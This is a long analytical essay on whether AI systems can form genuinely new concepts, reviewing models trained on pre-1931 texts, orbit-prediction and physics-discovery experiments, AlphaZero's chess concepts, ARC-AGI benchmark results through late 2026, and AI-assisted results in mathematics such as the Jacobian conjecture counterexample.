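Among models trained only on old texts, the largest with published details is talkie. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM from a corpus of 54 billion tokens (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They also list Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians built with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Independent researcher Michael Hla built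 GPT-1900 to see whether it could reach later physics, and *GPT-1905* has a cutoff just before Einstein's papers of that year. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model for imitating period style that took 90 hours and about $1,440 of computing to train.

Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Companies seldom publish this figure for their newest models, so the shortfalls below may understate the gap with the best current models.

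| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Corpus in tokens | Qwen3's training text is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | about 1,600 times |
| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 0.77 billion | 26.5 billion | about 1,400 times |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.29 billion | about 40 billion | about 900 times |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | about 670 times |
| Ranke-4B | 1913–1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion | about 450 times |
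| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | about 140 times |

Luo and colleagues trained on their corpus about two and a half times, but repetition helps only a little, because training on a book a second time adds less than training on a new one.

Old text is also harder to learn from, because software has to transcribe it from scanned pages. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models learned 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. If the 70% applies to talkie's corpus, its 260 billion tokens are equivalent to about 180 billion human-transcribed ones, and the shortfall grows from 140 times to about 200.

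The gap in computing power is larger still, since the models are also small. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × parameters × tokens. This gives about 2 × 10²² for talkie. It gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly 1,900 times as much, for the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, and they expect that to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is years behind current systems.

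### What happened when researchers asked for later ideas

In the most direct attempt, a project called Machina Mirabilis, Hla tried to get quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity from a model trained on pre-1900 data. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 张佳欣, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*, describes the project. Hla's prompts included descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and the elevator thought experiment, which helped lead Einstein to general relativity. In one answer, the model proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Most answers failed, and the model mainly imitated the language of old texts without connecting the phenomena correctly.

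The answer about pulses sounds like the modern idea of light quanta, but it may well be older. Newton had described light as a stream of particles, and nineteenth-century books discussed his theory at length. In 1905 Einstein added that the energy of each quantum depends on the light's frequency, ν. An electron then leaves the metal with an energy of at most

*E* = *h*ν − *W*,

where *h* is Planck's constant and *W* is the energy it needs to escape. This predicts that brighter light of the same colour releases more electrons but not more energetic ones. It also predicts that a graph of *E* against ν is a straight line with the same slope for every metal, which Robert Millikan confirmed about a decade later. Saying that light comes in independent pulses predicts neither the line nor its slope. A model that worked out this relation from the earlier observations would have made a much better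 case for a new concept.

Hla also used reinforcement learning to train GPT-1900 to explain why nineteenth-century physics cannot account for the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and the radiation of hot bodies. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists a physics score of 0.58 for this version, an earlier milestone, and names version 11 as the best. There are several reasons not to read the score as a measure of discovery:

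- The task tells the model which observations matter and that the old theory fails on them. Scientists had to find this out for themselves.
- If the grader knows modern physics, each reward carries information about the modern answer, and hundreds of rounds of training can steer the model towards it.
- The published version comes from the training step with the highest evaluation score, and picking the best of many scores tends to pick a lucky one.
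- This version started from a base model trained on 22 billion tokens. Hla's card for a cleaner version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, acknowledges that the standard base of that size includes some post-1900 data.

Levine and colleagues propose asking whether old-text models can reach later inventions and ideas, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. So far they have reported on an easier task, writing short programs in Python, which appeared about sixty years after talkie's cutoff. They showed the models a few example programs in each prompt and allowed 100 attempts per problem. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, talkie received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to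 a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. If so, it applied an old concept in a new setting, since mathematicians had used inverse functions long before 1930. The results show some generalisation beyond the training text, and they improve slowly but steadily as the models get larger, as one would expect if search and scale are the limit. However, results on simple programs don't show whether further improvement would lead to new concepts.

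*TimeCapsule* (2026) instead gives a model trained on old texts words from later periods. With an 1875 cutoff, the model responded to "computer" by describing an enlarged lung. According to the paper, computation in 1875 appeared mostly in actuarial tables and medical statistics, so the model went from calculation to vital statistics and then to disease. The paper treats this as an inference within the limits of the period's knowledge, but it is a chain of associations that solves no problem. Since the prompt did not pose a problem, the response is weak evidence about whether the model could invent a concept when it needed one.

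### Why failure says little so far

Models trained only on old texts do poorly even on material well within the knowledge of their time. Luo and colleagues gave several of them a multiple-choice test of grade-school science. On the harder questions, where guessing gets about 25%, the GPT-1900 base model scored 23.9%, TypewriterLM 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. A modern Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, under a third of talkie's size, scored 51.6%. Modern wording accounts for some of the difficulty. On a separate test of everyday reasoning, rewriting the questions in older prose raised GPT-1900's score from 32.3% to 36.0%. Hla gave GPT-1900 further physics training before asking it for new theories, but a model that began at chance level on school science would probably fail to find quantum theory whether or not an abstraction barrier exists.

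For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same architecture and training computation but with text from the web. Talkie does worse than its twin on average, but removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two perform similarly on language understanding and numeracy. Researchers could ask both models to explain the photoelectric effect from the same observations. If both fail, even though the twin's training text covers photons, talkie's failure probably has more to do with its size than with missing concepts.

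The models' training data also contains little of what Einstein read. Harvard Library's books make up 97.7% of the TypewriterLM corpus, and papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13%. The corpus is in English, as is most of talkie's. Einstein and many of the physicists he was responding to published in German. Hla's physics version of GPT-1900 can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, which leaves little room for a long derivation.

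Einstein and the model also had different amounts of time. Einstein worked on gravity from 1907 to 1915, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, and he could discard an idea, read more and come back to the problem months later. In a fairer comparison, many copies of a model would work for a long time, keep notes, criticise one another and request the results of experiments that were possible at the time.

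### Why success would need checking

Leaks and hints could make a model look more inventive than it is. Old books on the web often contain later additions, such as a modern editor's introduction, and databases misdate others. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, yet talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and had some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from their corpus, but still traced a response about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a long-running serial that the catalogue dated by its first volume.

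Training a model to hold a conversation can introduce more modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues trained talkie on question-and-answer pairs from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had one current Claude model grade its responses and another hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed only answers whose words appeared in an old source passage, apart from a short list of function words.

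Measuring how much later material got in is also difficult. Luo and colleagues asked models about events from before and after the models' training cutoffs, and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some further information. The better-scoring of the two TypewriterLM chat versions got 6.2% of the earlier events right and 0.1% of the later ones. The 0.1% is only limited evidence against leakage, because a model that gets so few events from its own period right would probably get most leaked events wrong too.

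Another method is to measure the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from each year. For talkie, this probability falls after 1930. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, found a gradual decline that began before the 1840 cutoff, because the court chronicles that dominate the model's later training material end in 1820. The probability also fell for a model whose training collection contained the history used in the test. A decline therefore does not prove that the training data is free of later text, and a single popular article on relativity could be enough to invalidate an Einstein test.

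Testers also need to check how much their hints give away. The elevator thought experiment contains much of the insight behind general relativity, so a model that receives it has less to discover. Testers could start with the raw observations, add one hint at a time, and record how many the model needs.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests avoiding leaks by testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. It adds that a system might rediscover old theories and still find no new ones in the real world. This may be partly because the remaining theories in physics are too complex or too hard to test by experiment.

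Rediscovery of a later idea from a clean corpus would be the strongest evidence against the claim that training on human writing prevents a system from forming new concepts. Given observations but no hint of the answer, the model would have to introduce an idea absent from its training text and use it to predict results it had not seen, such as the slope of the photoelectric line or the 1.7 seconds of arc. Repeating this for several discoveries would make luck and undetected leaks much less likely explanations. No model trained only on old texts has done this, and those tried so far were too weak for their failures to be good evidence that the barrier exists.

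## Can neural networks form concepts from raw data or a few examples?

Models trained on old texts still start with the human concepts of their period. Other experiments use no human writing and train a system on planetary positions, simulated experiments or games it plays against itself. Genewein and colleagues recommend this kind of learning as a way past the barrier, so these experiments also test their proposal.

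### Predicting orbits without gravity

Newton explained orbits with a formula for force. A sun of mass *M* pulls a planet of mass *m* at distance *r* with a force

*F* = *GMm*/*r*²,

where *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that sees only orbits comes to use anything like this. They simulated planets moving around suns and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict where each planet would go next. The network was about as large as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, and its training data ran to 20 billion tokens.

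The network predicted orbits very accurately. To find out what concepts its predictions relied on, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small amount of data for a new task, predicting the force on a planet. They call this an inductive bias probe. A few examples don't determine the rest, so how a network extrapolates from them depends on what it has already learned. A network that had learned something like force should have extrapolated correctly, but this one didn't. They then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. The best fit was a nonsensical law of force, and it changed when they switched to another sample of solar systems.

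Accurate prediction did not require the concept of force. A planet orbiting a single sun keeps tracing the same ellipse, so a network that is given enough of the orbit can work out the ellipse and predict the planet's later positions from it. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses almost eighty years before Newton published the *Principia*. Force becomes much more useful when one idea also has to explain comets and falling stones, and the training data contained neither.

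The network had never seen any human writing, so human writing can't have kept it from forming the concept. This is some evidence against the view that raw data alone will overcome the barrier.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) changed the design and got a different result. In the original experiment, the network received each coordinate as one of many numbered bins, with no information about which bins were close together in space. The follow-up used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from building up over long forecasts. With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When the researchers then shortened the span of past positions the network could use, gravitational force appeared in its internal representations.

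Some algebra suggests why the shorter window helped. Suppose the network sees only the last two positions, *x*ₜ₋₁ and *x*ₜ, a short time Δ*t* apart. Newton's laws give the next position as approximately

*x*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ + *a*(Δ*t*)²,

where *a* is the acceleration. The first two terms just continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The network has to work out the last one, and acceleration is force divided by the planet's mass. With a long window it could have traced an ellipse instead.

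The researchers did not give the network the concept of force or the inverse-square law, but they did supply the assumption that what happens next depends only on the immediate past. Physicists had to arrive at this very general assumption themselves. A program could easily try windows of different lengths, but it would need a basis for choosing the short one, because the ellipse-fitting network also predicts the training orbits well.

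### Building mechanics from simulated experiments

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that works on a wider range of tasks. It is given 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, with noise added to the measurements. The program starts with positions, times and the geometry of the apparatus, but no concepts of mass, energy or force. It picks an experiment and a few quantities, searches for combinations that stay constant or obey an equation of motion, and checks whether a law from one experiment also holds in others. It names useful expressions and uses them in later definitions.

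The program can also turn a measurement into a property of an object. If it hangs several balls from the same spring, each ball stretches the spring by its own fixed amount. The program can then use this amount to describe the ball in other experiments. The amount is the ball's mass, up to a constant factor, and mass was the earlier example of a concept that does more than abbreviate.

On average, the program built about 90 concepts and 50 general laws. The laws included Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation.

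The subtitle of *AI-Newton* describes the system as having no prior physical knowledge, which is true of the laws, but the designers built a good deal of physics into the method. They divided the world into balls and springs in advance and chose experiments in which the same quantities recur. They also gave the program a language that can express rates of change and sums over objects, and had it look for quantities that stay constant, which physicists took centuries to learn to do. The program is mainly symbolic, so it is better evidence of what computation can do than of what neural networks can do.

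*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports a similar result with an even simpler program, AlexNot, which contains no neural network. AlexNot evolves short programs that compress the data, and one version rediscovers differential equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy measurements over time. Here too, people had already decided which variables to measure.

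These programs show that a machine can build useful concepts from measurements when its designers have set up the search well, but not that the machine could have set up the search itself. The designers also knew what a good answer would look like, and Lenat's AM shows how easily such knowledge gets into the encoding unintentionally.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters did not have

Chess offers a case where the designers did not know the answer. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game from its rules by playing against itself, without human games, and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* whether AlphaZero had concepts that human players lack, and whether people could learn them. Hassabis, who later proposed the Einstein test, was a co-author.

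AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. Before it moves, the program also searches through possible continuations and prefers some to others. Schut and colleagues looked for a pattern of weights, *v*, that separates the preferred continuations from the rejected ones:

*v* · *z*(preferred) > *v* · *z*(rejected)

across many positions, with as few non-zero weights as possible. Such a pattern is a candidate for a concept, because it marks something that makes AlphaZero choose one plan over another. It has no name, and the method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what it might be.

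Many such patterns are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues kept only those that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They also required that a weaker version of the network could learn the pattern from example positions and then choose the same moves as AlphaZero in other positions.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried new positions built around the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

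The sample of four players is very small, and the study compared them only with their own earlier scores, so some of the gain could come from practice or from learning what kind of move AlphaZero tends to choose. Schut and colleagues also say only that AlphaZero "may" encode knowledge beyond what humans have. But the experiment meets several conditions of a fair test. We know what AlphaZero started with, the players applied what they had learned to new positions, and some of the best players in the world had not already mastered it. Lerchner would deny that the pattern was a concept before a grandmaster grasped it, but AlphaZero was already using it to choose moves.

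AlphaZero's designers supplied the board, the rules, a search procedure and the result of each game, which is much less help than AI-Newton had. The result matters most, because it provides a certain measure of success after every game, and AlphaZero can play millions of them. The chess training run that DeepMind published in 2018 took 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. Search against a clear score has also produced new learning rules for AI systems. Where no feedback is as quick and reliable as a chess result, AlphaZero's success is a much weaker guide to whether neural networks can form concepts.

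### Puzzles with a hidden rule

Human scientists rarely have millions of trials, and much of their skill is forming ideas from very little evidence. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) in 2019 to test for this ability. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and wanted puzzles that knowledge alone would not solve.

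Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the first grid contains red line segments and the second adds a cyan diamond placed symmetrically around each line. After two such pairs, the solver gets a new grid with lines in other places and has to draw the diamonds without being told that the lines are axes of symmetry. It has two attempts, and every cell must be right.

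The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting. Later versions keep this restriction and make the task harder:

- ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses rules with several steps, where each step depends on the outcome of the one before. Some symbols change their meaning with the context, and the designers chose puzzles that resist trying out every possible rule.
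- ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released in full in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win.

Scoring in ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions the player needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level at launch was

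(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%. The human figure came from the second-best of ten people who were playing for the first time.

In March 2026, Vahdati and colleagues compared the three versions of ARC-AGI and listed the best AI scores as 90.5%, 54.2% and about 13%. They took the decline as a sign of fundamental limits in how AI combines ideas. They also noted that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had already reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and the decline has since almost disappeared. The last column below comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

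| Version | What the solver has to find | March 2026 comparison | ARC Prize's best score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | A rule, from a few pairs of grids | 90.5% | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | A rule with several dependent steps | 54.2% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The controls, rules and goal of a game | 13% (six-game preview) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

Scores on the full version of ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster than the table shows. When the benchmark launched in March, the highest score among the leading models was 0.37%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later, and GPT-6 got almost everything right in September.

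Smaller systems also improved. ARC Prize runs a yearly competition in which entrants have limited hardware and no internet access. The best entry in 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 and cost $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winning team's press release, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25%, using open-source AI.

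GPT-6 is still expensive compared with people. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC-AGI-3 launched with 135 games, 25 of them public, so the hidden set in this run had at most 110 games, and the average cost was at least $170 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Could search explain the scores?

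A model could score high on the early puzzles by trying a very large number of answers. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle, at about $27 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times as much computing. Vahdati and colleagues put the cost of the larger run at $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at about $12 per puzzle.

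Under the search-cost view of concepts, a system with better ideas about which rules are plausible needs to try fewer of them, so the price per puzzle should fall as systems improve. It fell by a factor of 390 within a year. Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the fall to running fewer attempts in parallel, which fits the search-cost view, although cheaper hardware and more practice would also lower the price.

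ARC-AGI-3 is much harder to solve by search, because a player who doesn't know the rules has to use actions to discover them. With a setup that let it keep its reasoning, GPT-6 used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many per level. The score doesn't count internal computation, so GPT-6 may well have searched through long plans before moving. But that required a model of the game that made correct predictions, which GPT-6 had to form from a few observations.

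More computation did not reliably mean higher scores either. In ARC Prize's standard setup, GPT-6 scored 35.2% at a cost of $49,791 with its reasoning setting at "none", and 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 with the setting at its maximum. The extra reasoning lowered the total cost by reducing aimless play. When GPT-6 could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest setting.

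### Keeping track of what it has learned

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what the model is allowed to retain. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses long conversations to fit the context window. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the gap remained in December. GPT-6.2 scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% without it, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

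A memory problem can look like a failure to form an abstraction from its parts, as it did in a game that ARC Prize calls cd82. The player has to turn a bucket and pour paint from it to reproduce a picture. In May 2026 ARC Prize analysed 160 runs by two models that both scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth step that one action turns the bucket and another pours the paint, but it never combined the two. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of the game in July, once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. In the standard setup, no leading model had got past the first level.

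Even so, written notes should be able to preserve a compact rule. GPT-6 did much worse with notes alone, which suggests that some of what it had learned about a game was spread through its earlier reasoning and had not reached a form it could write down briefly. Human scientists also know more than they put in their notebooks, but they have to be able to communicate a concept before others can use it.

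When GPT-6 did write things down, it often invented a notation. In one game it referred to mechanisms by their colour numbers and recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning it would lengthen one and then shorten another. When it had access to a programming environment, it also wrote software for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and another that predicted how patrols move, and checked the predictions against what it saw. These programs resemble DreamCoder's library, except that nobody had built a library-learning procedure into the system. The pieces, such as coordinates, lengths and search algorithms, were all familiar from human programming.

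People had to build such procedures around earlier models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several agents from July 2026 that write a working program for each game and plan with it. One of them, Ryan Brown's Retrodict, makes another move only after its proposed rule accounts for everything it has seen so far. It scored 99.9% on the public games for $654. Jens Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, whose March survey had described interactive learning as unsolved, scored 100% on the same games with their own agent.

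### Could practice on similar puzzles explain them?

The hidden puzzles prevent a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of puzzles in the same style. Vahdati and colleagues report that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Large commercial models may also have learned the style. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report, describes a Gemini 3 model that correctly used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours.

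The best-documented doubt concerns Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, and it scored far higher than Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks training on puzzles of the same genre would produce this pattern, though the Witness results don't show what data Anthropic used.

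A model that states the rules before its first move is recognising a type of game, which involves no new concept. Human players do this too, and it can be very efficient, but it can also mislead. In the May runs, GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves looking for a ball and a paddle.

The Witness results predate GPT-6, so we can't use them to judge how much of its score depends on practice. GPT-6 wrote tools during play and extended them when new elements such as guards appeared, which suggests that it did more than recognise a genre. A stronger check would be to test it on games from designers who had never seen ARC-AGI-3, and to report its scores separately for familiar and unfamiliar combinations of rules.

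Very small systems give better evidence that practice and human text are not always necessary. Vahdati and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network by Liao and Gu with only 76,000 parameters. It applies minimum description length to the grids of each new puzzle, without training on other puzzles beforehand, and solves 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1. AlexNot, which uses no neural network, gets 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. These scores are far below those of the large models, but they cannot come from memorized human writing. The systems are helped instead by their design, such as AlexNot's built-in pattern matchers for core knowledge.

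### A rule that somebody designed

Even a perfect ARC score with no relevant practice would not settle whether a neural network can form concepts that humans don't already have. People designed every puzzle, and the foundation kept only those that people could solve. Each rule can therefore be described in terms that humans already use, usually elementary ones such as object, colour, reflection or order. The solver can also assume that there is a fairly simple rule and that the examples are enough to find it.

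Newton had to work out gravity without examples chosen to make the rule visible, and nobody could tell him which observations were irrelevant or confirm that he had finished. ARC measures what Boden calls psychological novelty, since the rule is new to the solver but already known to the designer. This makes it a good test of how quickly a system learns, but a system that could only recombine human concepts could in principle score 100%.

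ARC Prize regards GPT-6's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not as proof of AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas. These tasks will be difficult to score. If the designers know the new idea in advance, the test again requires a concept that somebody already has, and if they don't, they need another way to recognise a good answer. Chess avoids this problem because its rules define a win regardless of the ideas that led to it.

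### Which versions of the claim survive?

On its strongest reading, the barrier applies to all computation, and no machine can form a new concept unless an experiencing agent supplies it. AlphaZero is very hard to reconcile with this claim, because people gave it the rules and the scoring, and it arrived at patterns that strong human players had to learn from it. A defender could reply that all possible chess positions follow from rules that humans wrote down. The claim could then still hold for physics, but not for computation in general. The second orbit experiment weakens even that defence, because a network formed a representation of force from orbital positions alone. Its designers had given it a useful constraint, but not the concept.

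A narrower claim is that training on human writing prevents systems from forming new basic concepts. The experiments on orbits, mechanics and chess can't test this claim, because their systems learned from other data. The models tested on ARC were trained on human writing, and they learned the rules of unfamiliar games with fewer actions than a typical person. So models trained this way can learn some things that their texts don't describe. But learning those rules required no basic concept that the models lacked, so the ARC results don't refute the claim.

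The most modest claim is that machines can form new concepts without human help, but only rarely or with enormous resources. The orbit experiments partly support this. The first network trained on twenty billion tokens and predicted accurately, but it did not learn the concept of force. A network with a shorter window did, but a person had to think of shortening it. AlphaZero needed less guidance but many millions of games. The ARC results show that the resources required can fall very quickly, at least where the designers know that a rule exists and can check the answer at once.

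## Do AI's results in mathematics and science contain new concepts?

The open problems in mathematics that AI solved in 2026 are a harder test of whether a machine can form its own concepts than ARC puzzles are, because nobody knew their answers, while every ARC puzzle was designed by someone who did. People had worked on one of the problems for 167 years. A correct proof isn't enough to pass this test, because it can answer an old question using only old ideas. A proof contains a new concept only if its decisive step introduces an object or method that also makes other problems easier.

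### Two conjectures that fell to examples

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing is chosen well. Each point deep inside a grid with spacing 1 has 4 others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 is both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances of 5 into unit distances. Larger grids contain distances whose squares can be written as such sums in more ways, so the number of unit-distance pairs can grow slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs is always below *n*¹⁺ᵟ once *n* is large enough.

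In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that beats this limit for some fixed δ. According to Alberto Romero's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, OpenAI said this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield. Romero quotes mathematicians who took the result as proof that AI can have original and ingenious ideas. An original arrangement of points is enough to refute a conjecture, but the idea behind it becomes a concept only if it helps with other problems, such as the same question in three dimensions.

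A counterexample also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture applies, for example, to a rule that uses polynomials to turn three numbers into three others. The rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches small volumes around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points that are close enough together always end up in different places. The conjecture was that, for polynomials, this is true of any two points, however far apart. With other kinds of rule, distant points can easily end up in the same place. Similarly, nearby steps on a spiral staircase are never directly above each other, but steps a full turn apart are.

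Anthropic's Fable model found a polynomial rule that behaves like the staircase. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in three lines. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). This takes minutes to check by hand. For example, the last of the three outputs is

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*,

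which is 0 at the point (0, 0, −1/4), and at (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also 0.

Finding the rule was much harder than checking it. Three polynomials of degree seven have 360 coefficients between them, and by Tao's count, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to be zero. Even if each of the 360 could only be 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁰⁸ candidates. Tao therefore thinks brute force is very unlikely to find such a rule, so something must have narrowed the search.

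The counterexample is good evidence that something guided the search, but the formula doesn't show what. Mathematicians explained the example in geometric terms only afterwards, and Tao rewrote the explanation so that it relies on fewer lucky cancellations. He replaced ordinary three-dimensional space with an equivalent curved space inside five dimensions, where the rule looks more natural. The model may have used a similar geometric idea without stating it, or it may have combined partial patterns with a lot of trial and error. Researchers could look for such an idea inside the network, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero.

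### A method with human authors

The origin of the main idea is better documented for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. The open question was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time (blowup). One official version of the problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to construct such flows. As Tao (2026) explained in a post on September 8, they start from a flow and add a small, localised ripple on a much finer scale. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates the motion. They then add a still finer ripple, which the previous one amplifies, and so on. Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time if they get shorter quickly enough, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1. The ripples barely affect the larger flow, which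 makes them easier to control.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's constructions needed a rough outside force. By mid-August, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used several AI models to make the force smooth for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, and they published the result in early September. On September 8, OpenAI announced a blowup result with a smooth force for the full Navier–Stokes equations. Buckmaster credits the basic idea of his own work to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and says that no language model proposed it.

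Buckmaster also says that OpenAI turned to the forced version after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI has denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Whether the allegations are true matters a great deal for credit but much less for the abstraction barrier, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their idea. A model that used it was applying or rediscovering a human concept, however it arrived at the idea.

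On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup with no outside force. This is harder because, when a force is allowed, a constructed flow doesn't have to satisfy the equations exactly. The leftover can be called the force and only has to be smooth, whereas without a force it has to be zero. Matei Coiculescu joined them for the Euler version, and the three have written a human-readable proof of it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the Euler result as the best digested of the day's results, so it may be the first on which specialists can agree about what is new.

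### The Riemann hypothesis

The third result that day was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. It also implies that the maximum error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the given number. Riemann stated the hypothesis as a claim that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, all lie on a single line.

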